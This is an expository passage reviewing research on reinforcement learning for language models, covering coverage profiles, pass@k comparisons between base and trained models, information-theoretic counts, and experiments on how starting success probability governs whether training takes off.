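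Partial credit can also steer training away from the best response. Huang and colleagues construct a problem where the base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best response, yet ordinary policy-gradient training may need exponentially many steps to learn it. The average reward rises throughout, but at first the model shifts towards responses that are only decent, and the probability of the best one falls almost to zero. They call this coverage collapse, and it happens even with exact gradients and a penalty for moving away from the base model. It can't happen in quite this way with a right-or-wrong reward on a single problem, because the average reward is then the pass rate. In their analysis, regularly resetting the penalty's reference model to the latest model prevents the collapse. For most prompts, the model then stays at least half as likely as the base model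 to produce a best response.

### What pretraining has to supply

If the cost of the search depends on the base model, pretraining has to put enough probability on good responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with a coverage profile. For a comparison distribution $\pi$ and a trained model $\hat\pi$, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

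the share of responses from $\pi$ that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare. They prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the model makes $N$ attempts and keeps the one with the highest reward. For training methods such as GRPO, they describe the necessity of coverage as less well understood.

The results assume that the distribution behind the pretraining text gives correct responses some minimum probability. The model can then inherit that coverage. Suppose a response drawn from this distribution is correct 10% of the time, and only a share $\varepsilon$ of the responses drawn from it are less likely under the model by a factor of $N/10$ or more. Best-of-$N$ sampling then has an error of about $10\varepsilon$. The pretraining text doesn't need to contain a worked solution to every problem, since the results also cover new problems from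 the same distribution. But they offer no guarantee for tasks where that distribution almost never produces a correct response.

Low next-token loss doesn't guarantee good coverage, because loss is an average and coverage depends on the worst cases. Suppose model A makes every good response ten times less likely than a perfect model would. Its excess loss per response is $\log 10$, or 2.30. Model B is perfect on 90% of problems but makes good responses a billion times too rare on the other 10%. Its excess loss is $0.1\times\log 10^9$, or 2.07. Model A needs only about ten times as many attempts as a perfect model. Model B has the lower loss, but it will almost never find a good response on a tenth of the problems.

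Loss is even less informative for long responses. An excess of 0.01 per token adds up to 50 over a 5,000-token solution, and a bound based on loss alone can't rule out needing an astronomical number of attempts. *The Coverage Principle* proves that next-token training can do much better than this bound, because coverage can improve faster than loss and needn't get worse as responses get longer. But in a graph-reasoning test, coverage sometimes worsened while a measure of excess loss kept improving, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss isn't necessarily the best place to start reinforcement learning.

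### Counting bits

Another way to compare demonstrations with rewards is to count the information in each. If a model gives the correct answer probability $p$, seeing that answer provides $-\log_2 p$ bits. Learning only whether its own attempt was right provides, on average, at most

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits.

| Pass rate *p* | Correct answer shown | Pass/fail mark |
|---|---|---|
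| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.001 | 9.97 bits | 0.0114 bits |
| 0.000001 | 19.9 bits | 0.00002 bits |

At a pass rate of 0.001, the answer carries nearly 900 times as much information as the mark. The usual conclusion is that reinforcement learning is informative only once a model already succeeds fairly often. If every tenfold rise in the pass rate takes a similar amount of computing, most of the climb from one in a million happens while the marks carry almost no information. (That premise is shaky, because the scaling laws behind it describe loss rather than pass rates.)

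The two columns aren't quite comparable, because $-\log_2 p$ measures the surprise of one particular answer, while $H(p)$ averages over success and failure. At $p=0.9$, the formulas give 0.15 bits for the answer and 0.47 for the mark, but the mark can't provide more information than the answer, since anyone who sees the correct answer can work out the mark. A fair comparison averages both over the model's own uncertainty. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, seeing the correct one provides 1.49 bits on average, and a mark on a sampled answer provides 0.91. Averaging this way removes the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning at high pass rates, but the problem at low pass rates remains. If a model gives 1,000 answers equal probability, seeing the right one provides 9.97 bits and a mark provides 0.0114, the same as in the table.

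The gap looks even wider per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that pretraining can provide at most 16 bits per token early on and about 3 by the end. At 3 bits per token, a 10,000-token text could provide 30,000 bits, while a pass/fail mark on an attempt of that length provides at most one bit.

Not all the bits in these totals are equally useful. Most of the information in a demonstration concerns wording, notation and other choices that don't affect whether the answer is right, whereas a reward is entirely about success. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Over many attempts, the features that lead to success correlate with the reward, and the irrelevant ones average out. Fine-tuning on a demonstration can't separate them this way.

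They tested the idea by training only 13 parameters, 26 bytes in all, of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GRPO raised its GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while SFT with the same number of parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. So a tiny update can produce most of the benefit of reinforcement learning, at least for a model that already solves three-quarters of the problems. Qwen may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. The experiment doesn't show whether such an update could teach a skill that the model almost never displays. An update that small couldn't teach English to a randomly initialized model, for example.

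Bits can also measure how much each stage of training narrows down the possible responses. Random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would match a particular 20-token answer with probability $10^{-100}$. If pretraining and SFT raise that to 0.1%, they supply about 322 "bits of selection". If reinforcement learning then raises it from 0.1% to 90%, it supplies about 10. By this count pretraining and SFT supply nearly all the bits, though the last 10 turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. The split also depends on the length of the answer, since a longer answer is less likely to be matched at random, which increases the share from pretraining and SFT.

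The starting probability matters so much because a correct answer that is $b$ bits away takes about $2^b$ attempts to find by sampling, which is roughly a thousand for 10 bits and a million for 20. In the earlier example of six unusual steps, each with a one-in-twenty chance, the answer is about 26 bits away, so finding it takes about 64 million tries. If a checker confirmed each step before the model went on to the next, finding all six would take about 120.

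## Experiments that set the starting probability

Comparing released models is a poor way to test how much the starting probability matters. Models with different pass rates on a problem usually also differ in size, pretraining data and earlier fine-tuning, and any of these could explain why one learns more than another. Several research groups have instead set the starting probability themselves, by fine-tuning a model or writing its pretraining text, then run the same reinforcement learning on each version.

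### Raising and suppressing a single answer

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, changed how likely four Qwen models were to produce a target sentence, the box-of-chocolates line from *Forrest Gump*. To raise its probability, they fine-tuned each model on film quotations, with the target making up 20% of the examples. To lower it, they reversed the fine-tuning so that each step made the target less likely. They also kept an unmodified copy of each model. All the versions then went through reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, given only for the exact sentence and reduced if the model added extra text.

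The four raised versions started between 8% and 43% and finished between 92% and 100%. The other versions started much lower, and some also had a run with a dense reward, which gave credit for getting close.

| Version | Starting probability | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
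| Qwen2-1.5B, unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All four, suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the sparse reward, Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then climbed to nearly 100%. Clay and colleagues count the Qwen3-1.7B run as a failure because its reward curve stayed flat. But in the final test of 10,000 attempts, that model produced the sentence about twenty times as often as before, so a longer run might have succeeded. The versions at 0% made no progress at all. (No successes in 10,000 attempts means a starting probability below about 0.03%, though the suppressed versions were probably far lower.)

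The dense reward was based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's output into the target. It helped both small models, but an output with only a few wrong characters gets almost the full reward, so correcting them adds little. The raised version of Qwen3-1.7B produced the exact sentence less often with the dense reward than with the sparse one.

Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a competition problem from AIME 2025, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, which gives two lines containing 67 and 51 such pairs. Both lines pass through (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. For the dense reward, a second language model checked each attempt for five milestones worth up to 0.6 in total, such as factoring the equation correctly. The answer 118,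 which comes from counting (0, 0) twice, also earned 0.6, and the correct answer earned 1.

The unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got the answer in 5 of 128 attempts (3.9%) before training. After training, it got 13 (10.2%) with the sparse reward and 118 (92.2%) with the dense one. A version whose starting success rate had been raised to 26.6% reached about 86% with either reward. The suppressed version never gave the right answer, but the dense reward raised its average score to about 0.6, the most it could earn without that answer.

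Partial credit can therefore keep a run from stalling without any demonstration during reinforcement learning. But someone had to know the solution already, as with the token-by-token checker in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theorem. Each experiment also tested the model on the same target it was trained on, so neither shows a model acquiring a general skill.

Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviour with almost no starting probability. Their results support this for starting probabilities of roughly 0.5% to 4%, but no version with a measured starting probability of zero produced its target behaviour. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) offers some evidence that learning from a measured zero is possible. It describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that at first had no observed successes on a task, but learned it after a warm-up that rewarded the share of tests passed.

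The sparse-reward runs don't show a single threshold either. A starting probability of 3.5% was enough for the sentence, but 3.9% wasn't enough for the AIME problem, even though at that rate a group of eight attempts would contain at least one success 27% of the time.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found that models could learn from much lower average success rates. The task was to transform a five-digit string by applying two operations in sequences of two to four steps. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Qu taught three small models only the first operation, then fine-tuned them on either 100 or 300 worked examples combining the two. With 100 examples, none of the models solved any of 150 new problems in 64 attempts each, and they learned nothing from GRPO. With 300, they succeeded in 0.1% to 0.5% of attempts, and GRPO raised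 this to between 17% and 40%.

A model with an average pass rate of 0.1% can do much better on some problems. Gemma-3-1B had that average and had solved only three of the 150 problems, so its pass rate on those three must have averaged around 5%. Easier problems like these could supply the first successes.

Another of Qu's comparisons shows that a model can score zero on a test and still have some chance of being right. Three models that had learned both operations separately, but had never seen them combined, failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems. GRPO did not improve two of them, but the third, again Gemma, rose to 48%. It could improve because, according to its logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before training. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts.

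### The key and the hammer

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, 2026) studied these first successes in a puzzle where they could calculate the starting probability exactly. In a typical game, the player has a key and a hammer and must open a locked chest to leave a room. In a normal world, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In a changed world, the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt produces the same message in both worlds, so the player has to work out from repeated failures whether the world has changed.

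If 5% of worlds are changed, the probability of a changed world after the key has failed $k$ times is

$$\pi(k)=\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times0.2^k},$$

or 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. On the last try, the key wins with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$ and the hammer with probability $\pi$. The hammer is therefore the better choice once $\pi$ passes 0.44, which happens after two failures.

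The researchers wrote a program, the Bayesian player, that switches to the hammer with probability $\pi(k)$. They had it play 9 million games and trained small language models from scratch on the transcripts. These models matched its probabilities closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. GRPO made their choices more consistent, moving those figures to 10% and 77%. It moved the models towards the better choice in both situations, although it could have made them choose the key more often, since the key wins most games.

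To make the right action rare, the researchers mixed in games by a second scripted player that kept using the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to matter in the reinforcement learning. They varied the mixture so that a switch after two failures appeared in the pretraining text at rates from one decision in 23 down to one in 23,000. They then ran GRPO 210 times, with 102,400 attempts in each run.

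The test covered nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. The model learned to switch tools for none of the rules in 138 runs, for all nine in 53, and for some but not all in only 19. When the text showed the switch once in 23 decisions, the model learned more than half of the rules in 21 of 30 runs. When the text showed it once in 232 decisions or less often, the model did so in none of 90 runs. In those 90 runs, GRPO kept rewarding the key and reduced the small probability the model had given to the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

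When a run did start to improve, the model learned to try the other tool after repeated failures, not just which tool opens which chest. In one run, it never tried the other tool on one of the nine rules during training, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points because of its successes on the other rules. Similarly, practice on small graphs helped with large ones in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment.

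### Counting successful groups

Runs with the same settings could end in opposite ways, but Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that one number, calculated before training, predicted the odds. It is the expected number of successful groups, meaning groups in which at least one attempt switches at the right moment and wins. If $q_g$ is the chance that one attempt in group $g$ does this, and each group has $N$ attempts, the number is

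$$D=\sum_g\left[1-(1-q_g)^N\right].$$

This is close to the earlier formula for informative groups, but it counts only wins with the new action. A group of mixed results with the key is informative too, but it doesn't teach the model to use the hammer. The curve they fitted to 400 runs is

$$P(\text{take-off})=1-\exp\left(-e^{-5.75+3.47\log_{10}D}\right).$$

It gives about a 10% chance of taking off with 10 successful groups, even odds with about 35, and 90% with about 80.

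Suppose a run makes 102,400 attempts in 6,400 groups of 16, and every attempt has the same probability $p$ of succeeding with the new action.

- If $p=0.001$, a group has a $1-0.999^{16}=1.59\%$ chance of containing a success. The run can expect about 102 successful groups, and the curve gives it a 97% chance of taking off.
- If $p=0.0001$, the chance per group is 0.16%. The run can expect about 10 successful groups, and its chance of taking off is about 10%.

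A tenfold drop in starting probability thus turns a near-certain success into a probable failure, unless the model makes ten times as many attempts. In the actual puzzle, only the changed worlds count, and they make up one problem in twenty, so the model would need a success rate of about 2.4% or 0.2% on them to reach the same totals.

The same reasoning explains an odd result about group size. When the switch was most common, nine runs in ten took off with groups of 4 or 16 attempts, but only three in ten did with groups of 64 and one in ten with groups of 256, although every run made the same number of attempts. With groups of 256, a run covers just 400 problems, about 20 of which are changed worlds, so it can't have more than about 20 successful groups however often the model tries the hammer. A second success in a group adds little, because the first already pushes the model towards the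 hammer.

Each time a problem is repeated, the model makes a new group of attempts at it. Showing the model the same 400 problems eight times, with eight times as many attempts, raised the number of runs that took off from 1 of 10 to 10 of 10. Repetition also helped when the number of groups stayed fixed. With groups of 4, 6 of 10 runs took off when the model saw each problem once, and all 10 did when it saw fewer problems 32 or 64 times each. The formula predicts about 6 in every case because it uses the base model's success rate and doesn't account for improvement during training. After 100 steps, a model that had seen each problem eight times was six times as likely as before to win with a switch on those problems, and 2.5 times as likely on problems it had never seen.

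More attempts also helped when the text showed the switch once in 232 decisions. None of the original runs learned it, but with four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 did, close to the 15.1 the curve predicts. The researchers probably included these runs when fitting the curve, so the match is more evidence of a good fit than of a successful forecast. For a switch ten times rarer still, they estimate that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have a 50% chance of learning it. Restarting loses the progress a run has made. When they split a fixed budget into eight separate runs, at least one succeeded in only 3 of 10 trials, compared with 9 of 10 for a single long run.

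The figure of 35 successful groups depends on the training recipe. The researchers tested twelve changes to the recipe, and counting successful groups always predicted the outcome better than counting attempts or distinct problems. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer required two to three times as many successful groups, and dividing by the group's standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, required about one and a half times as many. If a recipe needed three times as many, the run with 102 would have about even odds instead of 97%. The researchers couldn't reliably predict how much the threshold would change for learning rates or model sizes outside the range they had fitted.

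### How much pretraining exposure a skill needs

A model's starting probability of solving a new kind of problem depends on what its pretraining text contained. Zhang and colleagues varied that text using their synthetic arithmetic problems, which can set the same calculation in different stories, such as counting animals in zoos or schools in cities. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on zoo problems of 2 to 20 operations, plus varying amounts of school problems of only 2. They then trained the models with GRPO on an equal mixture of zoo and school problems of up to 20 operations.

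Reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's abilities to longer school problems when the pretraining data contained no school problems or only 0.1%. It succeeded when they made up 1% or more of the data, even on problems of 20 operations. The model had seen worked solutions to long zoo problems and short school problems, but never to a long school problem, so it didn't need a demonstration of every combination it learned.

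The 1% figure depends on what the examples contain. When the school problems covered the full range from 2 to 20 operations, 0.1% was enough, and the model then improved on school problems even when GRPO used only zoo problems. But with 1% of short school problems, practice on zoo problems alone helped very little. School problems had to make up around 10% of the reinforcement learning problems before pass@128 on them rose sharply, by more than 76 percentage points.

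One per cent is also a lot of data here. The models trained on 10 billion tokens, so 1% is about 100 million tokens of worked school problems, in a language with a vocabulary of only 2,200 tokens. A rare skill in ordinary web text might have a far smaller share of the data but many more related examples in other fields, so the 1% figure is hard to apply to web text.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the problems used for GRPO, starting each time from the same model, which was pretrained on problems of up to 10 operations. Its reward barely rose when it trained on problems of 17 to 20 operations, but it improved steadily on problems of 9 to 12 or 11 to 14. The choice of training problems determined whether the model started with enough successes to learn from.

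### What carries over to large models

The basic mechanism should carry over to large models, because the policy gradient works the same way at any size, but the particular thresholds probably won't. In the hammer puzzle, all nine rules share one pattern, so a success on any of them pushes the model in the same useful direction. Successes in a mixture of algebra, geometry and programming may not reinforce each other in this way, and it isn't clear which should count towards which skill. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried to move the puzzle to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but they couldn't run the reinforcement learning because the model won only 60% of normal-world games, with most losses due to invalid replies.

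A model's size can also change which behaviour training favours. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on the same mixture of mathematics datasets. Reinforcement learning pushed the smaller model towards solutions written as simple code and the larger one towards solutions in ordinary English. Training did not always favour the format that was most common at the start. One small model began with 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in another, and training settled on the second. When the researchers doubled the first format's share of the pretraining data, training settled on the first instead, even though that format was less accurate.

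The closest test with realistic text gives the small studies some support. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of web pages, mathematics and code. They ran GRPO from checkpoints saved along the way, so the amount of pretraining set the starting probability. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems. GRPO could raise this to about 18%, but the result depended on the random seed. One run from this checkpoint improved a great deal, while another earned little beyond the small reward for correct formatting. By 10 billion tokens, this sensitivity had disappeared. We would expect this pattern if the early checkpoint were near a take-off threshold, but two example runs can't establish that the cause is the same as in the puzzle.

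Bansal and colleagues also found that groups of 5 and 64 attempts reached similar final accuracy, but the smaller groups usually needed less compute, especially on hard problems. GRPO helped the early checkpoints less on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics to pretraining increased the gain from GRPO much more than quadrupling the model's size did. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that exposure to the right material matters.

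A low starting probability is much less useful for predicting which individual problems will improve. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) examined eighteen training runs from two 1.5-billion-parameter models, using test problems that the base model solved in no more than about 10% of attempts. The correlation between the starting pass rate and the average improvement was only 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other. Largely the same problems improved in independent runs from the same base model, and this consistency implied that a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.9. Similarly, in the hammer puzzle, how often the model tried the hammer in a particular situation barely predicted whether it improved there. Improvement depended on whether performance in the run as a whole rose sharply.

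## Whether trained models solve problems their base models cannot

The experiments that set the starting probability mostly used small models and artificial tasks. Comparing a released model with its base model gives up control over that probability, but it covers real mathematics and programming. It also directly tests the claim that RLVR only makes solutions the base model already produces more frequent. If the claim is right, the base model should solve nearly everything the trained model can, given enough attempts.

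### Curves that cross

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues made this comparison for several families of models. For mathematics, they mainly used models that other groups had trained with GRPO directly from pretrained bases, namely Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion. The test problems ranged from GSM8K to the AIME 2024 competition, and they used the same prompts and settings for each trained model and its base.

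The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Two trained models with especially strong AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models with one attempt but still ended up behind. Base models also overtook trained models on programming problems and on mathematics problems with pictures.

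The trained models didn't seem to solve a different set of problems either. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. On Minerva, training moved the pass rates of many problems towards 1, but it also increased the number of problems with no successes.

Yue and colleagues then used perplexity to measure how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. If the model gives a solution of $T$ tokens a total probability of $P$, its perplexity is $P^{-1/T}$, which is low when the tokens have high probability on average. They drew 16 solutions from each model for two AIME 2024 problems. The trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own most typical solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that all the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model.

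Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is a poor test here because it averages over tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one step to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. Compared with a step the model was certain to take, this step raises the solution's perplexity by only about 1.4% but makes the solution a million times less likely.

The curve was different for a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Its pass@k stayed well above the base model's at every number of attempts. This shows that a stronger model's demonstrations can extend coverage, but not that they are the only way to do it.

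### Counting gains and losses

A pass@k curve shows only the net change in how many problems a model solves. If a trained model solves ten problems that its base model couldn't but fails twelve that the base model could solve, the curve falls by two problems and doesn't show the ten gains. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted gains and losses separately in *The Invisible Leash?*. They gave each model up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem, up to 16,384 at each computer-generated puzzle from the Reasoning Gym collection, and up to 2,048 at each question in other subjects, such as science and factual knowledge.

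| Trained model | Both solved | Only trained model solved | Only base solved | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2, 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

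Every trained model lost more problems than it gained, but these base models already solved most of the problems, so there were more to lose than to gain. ProRL v2 solved 48 of the 841 problems its base failed (5.7%) and failed 175 of the 2,563 its base solved (6.8%). The 7B Nemotron model solved 4.4% of the problems its base failed and failed 2.0% of those its base solved.

Some of this movement is noise. Even if training had changed nothing, a second round of sampling would move some problems in each direction, in roughly equal numbers. Noise could easily explain Phi-4's 16 gains and 23 losses, but not ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses.

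By contrast, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in May 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), which involved longer training on more varied tasks, let a 1.5-billion-parameter model solve tasks its base model never solved. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject and stopped too soon for real exploration. The team also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

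Such a result is stronger evidence the more attempts the base model got. Wu and colleagues included the puzzles that the ProRL team had singled out as hard for the base model, and allowed 1,024 to 16,384 attempts. Some gains remained, including on BoxNet, where the model plans how to move boxes to their targets, and on a puzzle about patterns in a row of cells. If the base model fails all 16,384 attempts at a problem, its pass rate is below about one in 5,500, at 95% confidence. This is strong evidence that it would rarely solve the problem in practice, but a long training run could still produce successes that rare.

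Across the non-mathematics domains combined, ProRL v2 solved 39 problems that its base model did not, but failed on 113 that the base model solved. It lost coverage even though its training regularly resets the penalty's reference model, the remedy Huang and colleagues derived for coverage collapse.

Cheng and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026, with 1,024 attempts per problem. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B on the same mathematics problems.

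| Model and benchmark | pass@1 before → after | pass@1024 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, CodeContests | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| Gemma, AIME 2024 | 24.4% → 27.8% | 80.0% → 76.7% |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
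| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

Coverage rose most on BoxNet, where both base models failed most problems even with 1,024 attempts. Qwen's coverage there rose from 34% to 51%, and reached 67% when Cheng and colleagues added programming problems to the training. They conclude that large gains generally appear where initial coverage is low. But Qwen's coverage also rose on AIME 2025, where its base model already solved 23 of the 30 problems, while Gemma's coverage fell on the same test.

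On AIME 2024, the trained Qwen model failed to solve two problems that its base model had solved, one three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. On AIME 2025, it solved two problems that the base model had not, one 24 times and the other once. A problem with a true pass rate of one in 1,024 has a 37% chance of producing no success in 1,024 attempts, so the two changes that rest on a single success mean very little, but the change from 0 to 24 is too large to be luck.

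Other changes were larger. Gemma's base model never solved one BoxNet problem that required an intermediate move, but after training on mathematics alone, the model solved it in 749 of 1,024 attempts. The pass rate rose from at most about 0.3% to 73%. Even if the base model had a tiny chance of solving the problem, this is a new ability for practical purposes. Training also had the opposite effect. Qwen's base model solved one programming problem 375 times, at least once with a fast method that sorts the numbers first. After training on mathematics and programming, the model never solved it because every program it wrote was too slow.

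### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts any right answer, however the model arrived at it. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues argue that base models often reach correct answers through faulty or incomplete reasoning, which makes their pass@k misleadingly high. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning written before the answer) are correct.

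The researchers compared DAPO-Qwen-32B with its base, Qwen2.5-32B, at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. The trained model scored higher on this measure at every number of attempts.

Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for answers alone should improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, and 90% of those end in the right answer, compared with 30% of the rest. The average reward is 0.42 and its standard deviation is about 0.49. In a large group, GRPO gives the attempts with sound reasoning an average score of about +0.97 and the others about −0.24, so training favours sound reasoning even though only the answer is checked. The argument assumes groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't explain how a model gets its first success.

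Faulty reasoning can't explain the whole crossing, however. Yue and colleagues had already read solutions to the hardest problems each model solved, those with pass rates below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The curves also crossed for programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

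The programming evidence is mixed, though. Wen and colleagues cite another group's model that stayed ahead of its base model at up to 1,024 attempts on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming problems. An automatic judge might also reject valid reasoning that is terse or badly laid out, which would probably hurt base models more. Guessing seems to make base models look better at mathematics than they are, but it's unclear by how much.

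### New routes and small samples

Training can also change how a model solves a problem it could already solve. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions from Qwen3-14B, both before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. A language model described the main strategy in each response and grouped matching strategies into "routes". For example, using algebra and searching through every case would count as two different routes, but changing the notation would not create a new one.

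The trained model used an average of 2.66 routes per question, fewer than the base model's 3.24. But 487 of its 3,840 responses, or 12.7%, used a route that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one programming question about finding two patterns close together, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of a list where the answer could be.

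Sixteen responses are too few to show that the base model couldn't use a route. A route it takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses, and 16 misses are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 17%. A second batch of 16 base responses would also contain some routes absent from the first, so an unknown part of the 12.7% is due to chance. The binary-search example shows a real change, since a shift from 0 of 16 to 11 of 16 is too big to be luck, but training could have made an uncommon method common rather than produced a new one.

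### Finishing, reliability and reach

Most reports of progress give single-attempt scores, which can rise simply because a model reaches the token limit less often. Evaluations limit the number of tokens in a response and count an attempt as wrong if it reaches the limit before answering. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) separated this effect from other causes of higher scores in 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All of them started from "thinking" models, which already reasoned at length before reinforcement learning.

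Yang separates finishing, which is how often a model answers within the limit, from reliability, which is how often its finished answers are right. Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 70% of those right, for a score of 42%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 72% of those right, for a score of 64.8%. In Yang's method, finishing contributes (0.90 − 0.60) × 0.72, or 21.6 points of the 22.8-point gain, and reliability contributes 0.60 × (0.72 − 0.70), or 1.2 points. A large gain in a model's mathematics score may therefore come mostly from learning to write shorter solutions.

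This happened often under tight limits. At 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change in score. Yang gave the base models 64,000 tokens on the problems where the trained models had done better at 4,000. The base models' score rose from 44% to 80%, above the trained models' 68% at the original limit. On problems chosen the same way at 8,000 tokens, the base models' score rose from 38% to 59%, closing most of the gap to the trained models' 65%.

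For 16 of the 20 models, the base model already finished at least 93% of its physics attempts within the limit used in training. Reliability rose in all 16, by an average of about 3 points. To see where the improvement came from, Yang had language models compare right and wrong solutions and look for the decisive step. In 26 cases where they found one, the base model had written that step in at least one of its attempts, but it often failed to carry the step through.

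Reach measures success on problems the base model couldn't solve. Yang counts a problem as unsolved if a model finishes all eight of its attempts and gets every one wrong. If $U$ is the set of problems unsolved by the base, $U'$ the set unsolved by the trained model, and $n$ the total number of problems, then

$$\text{reach}=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{q\in U}p_{\text{trained}}(q)-\sum_{q\in U'}p_{\text{base}}(q)\Big),$$

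where each $p$ is a pass rate estimated from eight attempts. Suppose there are 300 problems. The trained model solves three of the base's unsolved problems half the time, and the base solves one of the trained model's unsolved problems half the time. Reach is then (1.5 − 0.5)/300, or about a third of a percentage point. Subtracting the second sum matters because a model can fail eight times by bad luck.

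Reach never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics test sets. Yang also followed up 121 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. With 56 more attempts, the base model solved 87 of them. In another 22, the difference disappeared when Yang generated fresh samples. Nine differed only in the form of the answer. In the remaining three, the base model got the physics wrong every time.

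This high rate of false alarms is expected. A base model with a 2% pass rate on a problem has an 85% chance of failing eight attempts in a row, but a 68% chance of solving it at least once in 56 more. Selecting problems that only the trained model solved also favors cases where the trained model was lucky and the base model was unlucky. This lenient test should overcount newly solvable problems, so finding so few is fairly strong evidence that these models gained little ability to solve problems their base models could not.

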